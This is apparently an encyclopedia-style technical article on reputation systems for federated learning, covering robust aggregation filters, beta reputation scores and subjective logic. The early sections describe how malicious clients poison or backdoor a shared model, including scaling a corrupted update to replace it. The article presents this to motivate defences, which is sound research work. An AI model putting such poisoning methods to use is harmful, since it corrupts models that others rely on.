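# Reputation systems for federated learning participants

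## What a reputation system adds to federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that hold them, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and Google later used the method in its Gboard phone keyboard. Because the server never sees the data, it largely has to trust each client's contribution. To reduce this reliance on trust, a reputation system gives each client a score based on its behaviour over many rounds of training. The server uses the score to decide how much the client's next contribution should count, or whether to accept it at all.

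### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to combine the clients' work is federated averaging. At the start of round *t* the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters) written $w_t$. Client *k* has $n_k$ training examples. It adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error on those examples, and returns its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

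$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples across the clients in the round. The result is the same if each client sends only its proposed change to the model, called its update, and the server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1.0, and three clients. Client A has 100 examples and proposes +0.2, client B has 300 and proposes +0.4, and client C has 100 and proposes +0.3. Each client's weight is its share of the 500 examples, so the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The weighted average update is 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.34, which moves the parameter to 1.34.

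Now suppose C is malicious and sends −6.4. A and B still contribute 0.28 between them, C contributes −1.28, and the average is −1.0. The parameter lands on zero. C could have chosen any other target just as easily, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this holds in general: if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the distributed-computing word for a participant that may send anything at all.)

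An attacker often doesn't need to know the other updates, because honest updates are small late in training. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, describe an attacker who trains a corrupted model, subtracts the current model from it, and multiplies the difference by the inverse of the attacker's weight in the average. With 30 equally sized clients in a round, the factor is 30, and the corrupted model more or less replaces the shared one.

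Poisoning means sending harmful updates or training on corrupted data. Some poisoning ruins the model's overall performance. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally except on inputs that carry the attacker's trigger. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small visual mark that makes the model label green cars as birds.

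### Filtering one round at a time

The usual defence is to replace the plain average with something harder to drag around. These per-round filters use only the current round's updates, and four of them turn up again and again:

- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, leaving out of each comparison as many distant updates as there might be attackers.
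- Trimmed mean takes each parameter separately, drops the largest few and smallest few proposed values, and averages the rest.
- Median takes the middle proposed value for each parameter.
- Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit down to that limit, and leaves its direction alone.

In the three-client example, the median of +0.2, +0.4 and −6.4 is +0.2, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping one value from each end. Clipping at 0.5 changes C's update to −0.5 and the weighted average to +0.18. All three results are much closer to the honest answer of 0.34 than the unclipped weighted average of −1.0 is. Krum doesn't help here because its guarantee against one attacker requires at least five clients.

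*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the trimmed mean filter achieves essentially the best possible error rate for its problem. But part of that error grows with the share of malicious clients, and it can be reduced only by giving each client more data, not by adding clients. Experimental results on filters are mixed. Sun and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits, where most honest updates had a length below 2, and found that clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In *FLTrust* (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues ran an attack designed specifically for Krum on another digit task and raised the error rate of the Krum-trained model from 0.10 to 0.90.

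Honest clients also differ from one another, which complicates any filter. McMahan and colleagues included this difficulty in the original federated learning problem, since the messages and photos on one person's phone do not represent the population. Such data are non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". A children's hospital in a group of general hospitals will send updates that look odd, so a filter that discards odd updates will remove its contributions.

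Two rates measure how well a filter separates malicious clients from honest ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious clients it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest clients it flags. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and a filter flags 15 of them along with 8 honest ones. Its TPR is 15/20, or 75%, and its FPR is 8/80, or 10%. About a third of the flagged clients are honest. A stricter filter would catch more attackers but also flag more honest clients, such as children's hospitals.

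A single flag is therefore weak evidence, but a system that remembers past rounds can treat eight flags in ten rounds as stronger evidence than one. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) add in *FLARE* that filters without memory miss clients who behave well for several rounds and then attack. That argument seems fairly weak, because a filter with no memory also gives no credit for past good behaviour, and judges the attacking update as it would a newcomer's. A better case for memory is another attack in the paper, which mixes an honest update with a small, persistent drift that is too slight to detect in any one round.

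### The four parts of a reputation system

A reputation system needs evidence signals, a rule that accumulates them into a score, a use for the score, and an identity to attach it to.

The evidence signal is whatever the server measures about a client in one round. It can be a per-round filter's decision, so systems often combine filtering with reputation. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), for example, the signal combines whether a geometric filter accepted the client's update with a graded measure of how well the update agreed with the others, and it needs no test data. Younesi and colleagues use more kinds of evidence: how consistently a client performs, how statistically unusual its updates are, and how its behaviour changes over time.

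For the accumulation rule, the 2026 system uses a moving average. In its simplest form this is

$$R_t = \lambda R_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, s_t$$

where $s_t$ is this round's signal, $R_t$ is the score, and λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of older evidence. With λ = 0.9, a client that stands at 0.8 and then fails one round completely drops to 0.72. Ten failures in a row take it to about 0.28. Other systems count good and bad rounds and turn the counts into a probability.

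The system then has to act on the score. The server can admit only clients above a threshold, or it can keep everyone and give low scorers less weight, which is known as soft exclusion. Younesi and colleagues combine the two approaches, giving trusted clients full weight, suspicious ones partial weight and untrusted ones none. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a design with no central server, uses one score to choose participants, to weight their updates and to weight their votes on whether the new model is valid. This avoids keeping separate scores, but a participant with an undeserved high score benefits in all three steps.

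A reputation score has to be tied to an identity, which can be an account, a device key or a legal organisation. The score is of little use if a client with a bad one can rejoin under a new identity.

The vocabulary can mislead here, because some systems that speak of trust keep no history. In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset, which can have fewer than 100 examples, and trains on it to get an update of its own, $g_0$. It then scores each client's update $g_i$ by

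$$\text{trust score}_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr)$$

so an update that points the same way as the server's gets a score near 1, and one that points sideways or backwards gets 0. The server scales all the updates to the same length as its own and averages them with the scores as weights. In the next round it starts again from nothing. This is what the moving average above becomes when λ = 0. It has no need of lasting identities, since a client's name never enters the calculation.

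FLTrust keeps no memory of past rounds, but it is not obviously worse for that. Cao and colleagues report that its error rate on a digit task was 0.04 when 60% of the clients were malicious, colluding and using an attack tailored to it. Ordinary federated averaging had the same error rate with no attack. A reputation system therefore has to improve on good memoryless filters, not just on a plain average.

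### From auction sites to federated learning

Reputation systems developed in online markets, where people had to decide whether to send money to strangers. By 2000, eBay let the buyer and seller in each transaction rate each other and displayed the running total next to each user's name.

People were gaming the ratings almost at once. In spring 2000 an abstract painting that resembled the work of the American artist Richard Diebenkorn went from 25 cents to 135,805 dollars on eBay. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, recount that two of the fraudsters had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The journalist Dobrzynski, in *the bidding game*, traced 33 user names that kept bidding on one another's items and posting glowing testimonials. The seller had even bought a two-dollar CD from himself under another name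 and left a comment calling himself "a really cool guy". Prosecutors later charged three men with creating more than 40 user names, according to CBS News' *Charged With Inflating eBay Prices*. (Accounts of how the sale collapsed differ. Jøsang and Ismail have the buyer growing suspicious, while CBS News has eBay dissolving the sale after finding that the seller had bid on his own painting.)

Jøsang and Ismail concluded that someone with a good reputation can exploit it to commit one large fraud. Both eBay tricks have counterparts in federated learning. A client can behave well until its score is high and then attack, and one attacker can run several clients, known as Sybils, that make each other look normal.

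Reputation systems came to federated learning in 2019 from crowdsensing, where phone owners collect measurements for someone else and researchers were already scoring them on their record. In *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) argued that a client caught misbehaving in one training task could be picked again for the next because nobody kept "time-accumulated metrics". In their scheme, whoever runs a task admits only candidates whose reputation exceeds a threshold. In each training round, detectors look for poisoned updates and for lazy clients that skip some of their data. Each detection is recorded as a negative interaction, and the record is used to calculate the client's reputation for later tasks.

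"Reputation" means something slightly different in federated learning than it did in earlier online rating systems. Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* treats reputation as a collective measure drawn from a community's ratings and trust as one party's private judgement, so a person can sensibly say "I trust you despite your bad reputation." In much of federated learning, the server is the only rater, so its score is closer to private trust. The scheme by Kang and colleagues is closer to the older sense of reputation because its task publishers pool their opinions. Having the server do the rating avoids some of eBay's problems, such as buyers who don't leave feedback. However, the server must guess what a client did from its update alone, whereas an eBay buyer knows whether the parcel arrived.

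### Malice, honest failure and who the clients are

Many bad updates come from non-malicious clients. Kang and colleagues mention phones that are low on energy or moving too fast to collect good data. Avent and colleagues add low-resolution cameras, users who tap the wrong label, and software bugs that invert the pixels of every image before training, which the server cannot directly detect. These failures generally do less damage than attacks but may well be more common.

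A reputation score records that a client's updates have been poor but not why, so a client with a broken camera and a careful saboteur can end up with the same score. This hardly matters for protecting the model in the next round, but it matters a lot afterwards, because a client with a bug should be able to regain its reputation once the bug is fixed, and a saboteur will use the same process. Younesi and colleagues let temporarily unreliable clients recover, which is one reason they prefer reducing a client's weight to expelling it.

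Whether a server can keep reputations depends on which of two settings described by Avent and colleagues it operates in. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and the server can identify each one and expect it in most rounds. In the cross-device setting, the clients are up to ten billion phones or other devices. They have no client identifiers, and each will probably take part only once in a given task. For example, using numbers in the paper's typical range, a task with 1,000 rounds and 1,000 phones per round has a million places, which is one for every ten phones in a population of ten million. Many cross-device systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the server has no individual update from which to take an evidence signal.

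Organisations in cross-silo learning have ways of dealing with each other besides reputation, although reputation seems a natural fit there and one malicious member can do far more damage than one phone among millions. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, and the remedies for distrust that came up were a central coordinator and legal contracts. They also note that the most prominent systems in production are cross-device, where lasting scores are hardest to keep. Much of the reputation research assumes a setting between cross-silo and cross-device. In Kang and colleagues' system, phones and vehicles register an identity before joining. Younesi and colleagues test with 100 clients, and *OpenCLAW-Nexus* runs on 1,000 machines across three cloud providers.

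## Beta reputation: counting good and bad rounds

The simplest way to turn a client's history into a score is to count its good and bad rounds. After each round, a filter or test classifies the client's update as good or bad, and the server keeps two totals, *r* good rounds and *s* bad ones. The share of good rounds is a poor score when a client has few recorded rounds. A client whose only round was good would have a perfect 1, and a client with no rounds would have no score. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail designed for online markets, uses probability theory to solve both problems, and several federated systems have adopted it.

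### From counts to a score

Treat the client as a biased coin that comes up "good" with some unknown probability θ. Before any evidence arrives, assume that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). For a given θ, the chance of one particular sequence of *r* good and *s* bad rounds is $\theta^r(1-\theta)^s$. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each θ after the evidence is proportional to its plausibility beforehand times this chance. The prior is flat, so the result (the posterior) is

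$$p(\theta \mid r,s) = \frac{(r+s+1)!}{r!\,s!}\;\theta^r(1-\theta)^s$$

where the fraction only makes the total probability equal 1. This is the beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, or Beta(*r* + 1, *s* + 1) for short. The reputation score is its mean, which is also the probability that the client's next round will be good:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 \theta\, p(\theta \mid r,s)\, d\theta = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

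Every client starts with one imaginary good round and one imaginary bad one, so a newcomer scores 0.5. A good first round raises that score to 2/3.

Jøsang and Ismail work through the case of seven good outcomes and one bad. The score is 8/10, or 0.8, somewhat below the raw share of 0.875 because the imaginary rounds pull it towards the middle. (They call 0.8 the most likely value of θ, which is a slip. The curve peaks at 0.875, and 0.8 is its average.)

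A client with 7 good rounds out of 8 has the same raw share of good rounds as one with 70 out of 80, and their scores are fairly close, at 0.80 and 0.87. But the standard deviation of the posterior is 0.12 for the short record and 0.04 for the long one. The chance that the client's true rate is below 0.7 is still about 20% on the short record, compared with about one in 6,000 on the long one. A server that uses only the mean ignores this difference, which is why subjective logic represents uncertainty as a separate number.

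### Forgetting old rounds

Clients change. A phone's camera breaks or a hospital replaces its scanner, and the old record then describes a client that no longer exists. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by multiplying both totals by the forgetting factor λ before adding each new verdict. If $g_t$ is 1 for a good round and 0 for a bad one, then

$$r_t = \lambda r_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + (1-g_t)$$

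A verdict from *n* rounds ago now has $\lambda^n$ times the weight of a new one. The recursive form also saves memory, since the server stores two numbers per client instead of the full history.

Forgetting limits how much evidence the server can hold. If a client has one verdict per round, its two totals add up to 1 + λ + λ² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − λ), a standard result that Jøsang and Haller use in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*. This limit is 10 rounds' worth of evidence for λ = 0.9, 20 for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Under λ = 0.9, a client that has behaved perfectly for a thousand rounds therefore has no more evidence behind its score than one with ten good rounds and no forgetting, and its score can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. With λ = 0, only the latest verdict counts, and the best possible score is 2/3.

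In exchange, the score responds faster to changes in behavior. Jøsang and Ismail simulate a party that behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without forgetting, the score falls back to 0.5 only after the last bad round. With λ = 0.9, it falls below 0.5 after seven bad rounds and finishes at about 0.14.

An exponential moving average, the other accumulation rule introduced earlier, is nearly the same as a beta score. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses a beta score with λ = 0.95 in which the imaginary starting rounds fade along with the real ones. Once the starting rounds have faded, the two totals sum to 20, so each new verdict moves the score one twentieth of the way towards 0 or 1, just as it would in a moving average with λ = 0.95.

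The beta score and the moving average differ mainly for newcomers. Starting from 0.5, ten good rounds bring this beta score to 0.94 and the moving average only to 0.70, because the beta score takes large steps while it has little evidence. The *OpenCLAW-Nexus* paper notes another advantage, which is that one divided by the sum of the totals measures uncertainty and so distinguishes a newcomer at 0.5 from a veteran at 0.5. A moving average with a counter could do the same, because this measure depends only on how many verdicts the client has received.

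### When forgetting helps

Designers mostly choose λ by hand. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, asked when forgetting improves predictions. In their first example, five good outcomes precede a bad one. The plain beta score is then 0.75, but with λ = 0.5 it is just under 0.5, so one failure has cancelled five successes. That drop is sensible if the party has just changed for the worse, but much too large if it fails at random one time in six.

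They modelled a party that moves between hidden states, each with its own probability of good behaviour (a hidden Markov model). They derived a formula for the average squared gap between the beta score and the true probability that the next outcome is good. Their running example has four states, with probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each outcome, the party stays in its state with a fixed probability, which they call its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random.

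For parties with a stability below 0.5, the error was smallest with almost no forgetting. Such a party switches so often that its latest behaviour reveals little, and its long-run average is the best available guess. A party with a stability of exactly 1 never changes, so the server should forget nothing in that case either. Forgetting helps in between, when a party stays the same for a while and then changes. If λ is too low, the server has too few rounds to judge the party's current state, and if it is too high, the score blends several states together.

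Above a stability of 0.9, the error becomes very sensitive to λ. Many real clients are probably in this range. For example, a device that breaks down about once in 100 rounds has a stability of roughly 0.99 while it is working. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Buchegger and Le Boudec, λ = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays constant. If clients are expected to stay the same for about 100 rounds, the rule gives λ = 0.99. But it doesn't include a method for estimating *m*, which is usually no easier for a federated server to estimate than λ.

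### Adaptive Federated Averaging

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) describes an early federated system built around the beta score. Its method, Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), filters the updates in every round, adds each result to the client's count of good or bad rounds, and uses the resulting score to weight the client's update in the next average.

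The filter begins with an average of all the clients' models, in which client *k* has weight $p_k n_k$, its score times its number of training examples. The server then computes the cosine similarity between this average and each client's model, which is 1 when the two point the same way. AFA assumes that more than half the clients are good, so the median similarity should be that of a good client. Bad clients pull the mean away from the median, and this shows the server which side to search. If the mean is below the median, it discards every client whose similarity is less than

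$$\text{median} - \xi\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the similarities and ξ is 2 to begin with. Otherwise it discards those above the median plus ξσ.

The server discards clients that are too similar to the average because a faulty client that sends enormous numbers pulls the average toward itself. Its similarity then ends up close to 1, while everyone else's drops. After discarding the suspects, the server recomputes the average and repeats the test until it finds no more to remove, raising ξ by 0.5 each time to protect honest clients.

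Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and seven have a similarity of 0.9 while three attackers have 0.1. The mean is 0.66, the median 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.37, so the cutoff is about 0.17, which removes all three attackers. They fall only just below it because their low scores inflate the standard deviation used to set it.

For the score, AFA starts each client with three imaginary good rounds and three bad ones instead of one of each. This makes the score steadier at first:

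$$p_k = \frac{r_k+3}{r_k+s_k+6}$$

A client with ten good rounds has a score of 0.81, and a client with five good and five bad rounds has a score of 0.5. If they have the same amount of data and both pass the filter this round, the second client's update gets about 60% as much weight as the first's. An update that fails the filter gets no weight, regardless of the client's score.

AFA also permanently blocks persistent offenders, using the whole posterior instead of just the mean. The server blocks a client once the probability that θ is 0.5 or less exceeds 0.95. For a client that fails every round from the start, this probability is 0.945 after five rounds and 0.967 after six, so the formula requires six failures. The paper gives the minimum as five and reports blocks after five in its experiments, perhaps because of how it numbers the rounds.

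Muñoz-González and colleagues describe their model of the client as a hidden Markov model, like the one ElSalamouny and colleagues used. But their update only adds each verdict to the totals, which gives the plain beta score with λ = 1. That score suits a client whose behavior never changes.

They tested AFA on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing, spam emails and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with 10 or 100 clients, 30% of them bad. The bad clients either added large random noise to the model, trained on noisy inputs, or set all their training labels to zero, an attack known as label flipping. The comparison methods were plain federated averaging, the median, and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. With ten clients, the test errors were:

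| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, label flipping | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2.8% | 3.0% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| Federated averaging | 2.6% | 8.5% | 30.1% | 72.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 4.0% | 79.0% | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| Median | 2.8% | 11.6% | 32.6% | 44.0% |

On the digits, both robust filters did worse than plain averaging under label flipping. This weakness depends on the setting. With 100 clients, Multi-Krum had an error of 4.6%, while federated averaging had an error of 90.2%. Across 32 comparisons, AFA was significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and worse in one, and better than the median in 20 and worse in two.

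On three of the four datasets, AFA blocked every bad client, usually within ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20% of the clients with noisy images in the ten-client setting and 2.7% in the 100-client setting. The model's error was still about the same as with no bad clients, so accepting their updates was arguably right.

With 100 clients, the server took 0.35 seconds per round to combine the updates using AFA, compared with 4.51 seconds for Multi-Krum, 3.68 for the median and 0.03 for the plain average. In the random-noise scenario, blocking clients reduced communication between the server and clients by 28.5%.

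The comparison can't show how much of this is due to memory, because AFA differs from its rivals in both its filter and its scores. The filter already discards every update it flags, so against clients that misbehave in every round, the score may add little beyond saving communication. The test conditions also favour counting, because every client's data came from the same random split and bad clients misbehaved in the same way throughout. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks, such as backdoors, could still get through.

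### Other federated uses of the beta score

A beta score can use other tests of whether a round was good. *Hire When You Need to* (2023), a paper on federated learning where the organiser recruits clients by auction, counts a round as good if the client's model performs at least as well as the previous shared model. A discount factor gives older rounds less weight, as in the original beta system.

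Song, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reputation-Based Federated Learning for Secure Wireless Networks*, use the score to decide which devices send updates, since a wireless network has limited capacity. They also add a fairness constraint. Without one, a scheduler could keep choosing the same high scorers, and a device with an unlucky start would have no chance to improve its record. They derive how the speed of convergence depends on the quality of the wireless channel and the strength of malicious devices' attacks. Stronger attacks slow training more as the share of malicious devices grows. In their simulations, the system distinguished malicious devices from normal ones and withstood several attacks of varying strength and frequency.

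### Where the assumptions break down

The beta score assumes that a verdict of good or bad captures what matters about a round, that each round is separate evidence, that the client's behaviour is stable, and that the verdicts are informative. All four assumptions are hard to satisfy in federated learning.

If a client has 70 good rounds and then sends one successful backdoor, its score is 71/73, or 0.97, even if the server catches the backdoor, because a disastrous update counts the same as one that barely fails the filter. Jøsang and Haller point out that good-or-bad ratings also can't distinguish a party that is always average from one that is excellent half the time and terrible the other half. They solve this by allowing several grades, such as five levels from worst to best, and keeping a total for each. The original beta system has a partial remedy, since feedback can be a mixture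 of good and bad and can carry extra weight when more is at stake. A server could therefore count a harmful round as ten bad ones, but it would first need a way to measure the harm.

Independence between rounds is probably the least realistic assumption. A children's hospital whose updates look odd this round will have the same patients next round, so its updates will probably look odd again. The server counts each repeated flag as new evidence, which raises the confidence of its estimate without adding information. Under AFA's rule, six flags in a row are enough to block the hospital permanently.

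Something like this may have happened when Grama, Musat and colleagues (2020) tested AFA on heart disease records in *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare*. They divided 207 training records among five clients, made one client malicious and one faulty, and added noise to the updates to protect patients' privacy. AFA blocked both bad clients and one of the three honest ones. They don't say why, but with about 41 records per client, one set of patients could easily look unusual in every round. The mistake did not affect the final model, whose error was close to 9%, but it shut an honest client out of the project. In a second experiment, on diabetes records with ten clients, AFA could again block honest clients, usually late in training, unless its settings were carefully tuned.

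Suppose a client's equipment fails after 20 good rounds and every later update is bad. AFA gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones, so it needs 33 bad rounds before it blocks the client. Adding a forgetting factor of 0.9 would cut this to about 16. The per-round filter can still discard the bad updates during the delay, so for an ordinary breakdown the delay mostly wastes communication. The delay is much more useful to an attacker who builds up a good record on purpose.

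The last assumption often appears as a requirement that the filter be right more often than wrong. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* calculates that if each verdict is wrong with probability η, the expected gap between honest and malicious clients' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2η, and so vanishes when η reaches one half. In that system, three or more evaluators test each update on separate parts of a public dataset and take a majority vote. If three evaluators are each wrong 15% of the time, and their mistakes are as correlated as the measurements suggested, the paper puts the vote's error rate at no more than 16.9%. The gap is then at least about two thirds of what perfect verdicts would give.

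The filter only has to flag malicious clients more often than honest ones. With enough rounds and little forgetting, an honest client's score settles near 1 − FPR and a malicious client's near 1 − TPR. For example, a filter with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 5% misses most attacks, but malicious clients still end up with scores near 0.70 and honest ones near 0.95.

In the *OpenCLAW-Nexus* trial, where a fifth of the machines were unreliable, the scores took about 50 of the 100 rounds to separate honest machines from unreliable ones. Until then, the system performed about as well as ordinary federated averaging. By the end, honest machines scored above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The unreliable machines sent bad updates only 40% of the time, so by the paper's formula their scores should have settled at roughly 0.6. The paper does not explain the difference.

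An average false positive rate can also hide a client whose honest updates are flagged far more often. If a filter flags 10% of honest updates overall but 60% of the children's hospital's, the hospital's score will settle near 0.4 however long it participates. AFA can make this worse, because its filter compares updates with an average weighted by the clients' scores. As the hospital's score falls, the average moves further from its updates, which makes them more likely to be flagged.

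## Subjective logic: uncertain scores and second-hand opinions

Subjective logic extends the beta score by storing uncertainty as a separate number, so a newcomer no longer looks the same as a client with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones. Jøsang, who introduced it around 2000, also gave it rules for using the experience of others, so a server can score a client it has never worked with. This is useful when several organisations recruit from the same pool of phones or vehicles, the situation Kang and colleagues designed their 2019 scheme for.

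### Opinions

An opinion about a client consists of a belief *b* that the client is reliable, a disbelief *d*, and an uncertainty *u*. Each lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. For a client with *r* good rounds and *s* bad ones,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 stands for the two imaginary rounds that every client starts with under the beta score, so *u* is the share of the evidence that is imaginary. To turn an opinion into a score, the server also needs a base rate *a*, the probability it would assign to a client it knew nothing about. The score is the expected value, *b* + *au*, which equals the beta score when *a* = 0.5.

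| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| 70 good, 10 bad | 0.854 | 0.122 | 0.024 | 0.87 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

The base rate lets the server use what it knows about clients in general. If nine out of ten past newcomers turned out to be honest, it can set *a* to 0.9. A newcomer then starts at 0.9, slightly above the 0.88 of the client with seven good rounds and one bad. The score of the client with 100 rounds hardly changes, because so little of the opinion about it is uncertain.

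The 2 can also be changed. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) replaces it with a constant *c*, described as a soft threshold on the amount of evidence. Uncertainty falls to one half after *c* rounds, so a cautious server could set *c* to 10.

### Passing on and combining opinions

Suppose server A has never worked with a client, but server B has seen it complete seven good rounds and one bad one. B reports its opinion, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). How much weight A should give this opinion depends on how much A trusts B as a judge of clients, which Jøsang calls referral trust. He distinguishes it from functional trust, which is trust in someone's ability to do the job itself. For example, a company that trains excellent models may still rate its clients carelessly.

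Say A's opinion of B as a judge is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The discounting rule multiplies B's belief and disbelief by A's belief in B, and moves everything else into uncertainty:

$$b = 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$$
$$d = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$
$$u = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

The result is (0.35, 0.05, 0.6), with an expected value of 0.65 instead of B's 0.8. If A distrusted B completely, the result would be (0, 0, 1), as if B had reported nothing. Jøsang also considers treating criticism from a distrusted source as praise, on the principle that my enemy's enemy is my friend, but warns that this quickly leads to several levels of deception. For example, a liar who knew the rule would praise the clients he wanted to harm.

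Now suppose A works with the client for two rounds, one good and one bad, and forms its own opinion, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The fusion rule combines it with the discounted one:

$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}$$

with disbelief following the same pattern as belief. This gives (0.406, 0.219, 0.375) and a score of 0.59. The formula looks arbitrary, but all it does is add up rounds. B's discounted opinion is worth 1.17 good rounds and 0.17 bad ones, and A's own is worth one of each. The totals are 2.17 and 1.17, and putting them into the definition of an opinion gives the same answer.

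### Recruiting clients by reputation

Kang and colleagues assume there are many task publishers, organisations that each want a model trained and run their own server. A publisher announces a task, and devices apply with their identity and a description of their data. Each publisher can choose its own reputation threshold for admission or calculate one from the mean and standard deviation of the applicants' scores.

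The publisher looks for lazy clients by checking training time, which should be proportional to the amount of data. A client that claims 10,000 examples but finishes in the time needed for 1,000 has probably skipped most of them. Clients report their own times, so the scheme relies on secure hardware from Intel to prevent false reports. The publisher can check for poisoning with Reject on Negative Influence when clients have similar data. This method rejects updates that make the model perform worse. For non-IID data, Kang and colleagues suggest FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar.

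The publisher leaves failed updates out of the average and records a negative interaction for each. A round without a failed update counts as positive. When the task ends, the publisher signs its counts and opinions and posts them to a shared ledger, where other publishers can read them. Roadside units and base stations maintain the ledger, and its past entries are hard to alter.

The scheme departs from standard subjective logic in how it measures uncertainty. It sets *u* to the probability that a data packet between client and publisher gets lost, and divides the remainder according to the counts of positive interactions α and negative interactions β:

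$$b = (1-u)\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad d = (1-u)\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The score is *b* + γ*u*, where γ is a constant that serves as the base rate. Basing *u* on connection quality seems hard to defend, because a client with one good round and a client with a thousand get the same opinion if their connections are equally good.

Three weights adjust the counts. The detailed formulas come from an earlier paper by Kang and others on vehicle networks, *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (2018):

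- Timeliness: interactions from the last three days have a weight of 0.6, and older ones 0.4.
- Effect: negative interactions have a weight of 0.6, and positive ones 0.4. (The 2019 text has positive interactions weighing more, but it takes its numbers from the 2018 paper, so this is probably a slip.)
- Frequency: a publisher's opinion of a client counts for more if the publisher deals with that client more often than with its other clients.

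For example, a client might have ten good and five bad rounds in the last three days and ten good rounds before that. Its weighted good count is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4.0, and its weighted bad count is 5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8. The good share is therefore 0.69, compared with 0.8 in the raw counts. If the connection loses 20% of packets, the opinion is (0.55, 0.25, 0.20), and with γ at 0.5 the score is 0.65.

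The publisher then averages the opinions that other publishers have posted, using the frequency weights, and fuses this average with its own opinion. A recommender's influence therefore depends on how often it deals with the client. The publisher never applies the discounting rule, so the quality of a recommender's past recommendations doesn't affect its influence.

### Simulated results

Kang and colleagues simulated ten clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. Four had good data, four had images of only some of the digits, and two were attackers who changed the labels on some of their images. In a severe case, with 90% of the attackers' labels changed and very uneven data among the second group, the model reached 76.12% accuracy. They report that this is 7.7% below the accuracy with a single attacker, a loss that a reputation system ought to prevent.

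To test the score itself, they had a client behave well for six tasks and then train on bad data with a probability of 0.8. They compared their three-weight scheme with ordinary subjective logic and a simpler rule, the aggregated trust value, which is based on the difference between good and bad events divided by the total. The client's score fell under all three. It fell fastest under the three-weight scheme at first, but after 12 iterations it fell faster under the simpler rule.

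The most relevant test varied the threshold below which a publisher treats a client as malicious or unreliable. Higher thresholds gave more accurate models. The simpler rule did better than the three-weight scheme at low thresholds and equalled it above 0.35. Above 0.45, ordinary subjective logic matched both. The extra weights therefore never produced a more accurate model than the simpler rule. Kang and colleagues argue that the simpler rule overreacts to recent failures and can exclude good clients for honest mistakes. That is plausible, but they don't report how many good clients each method excluded.

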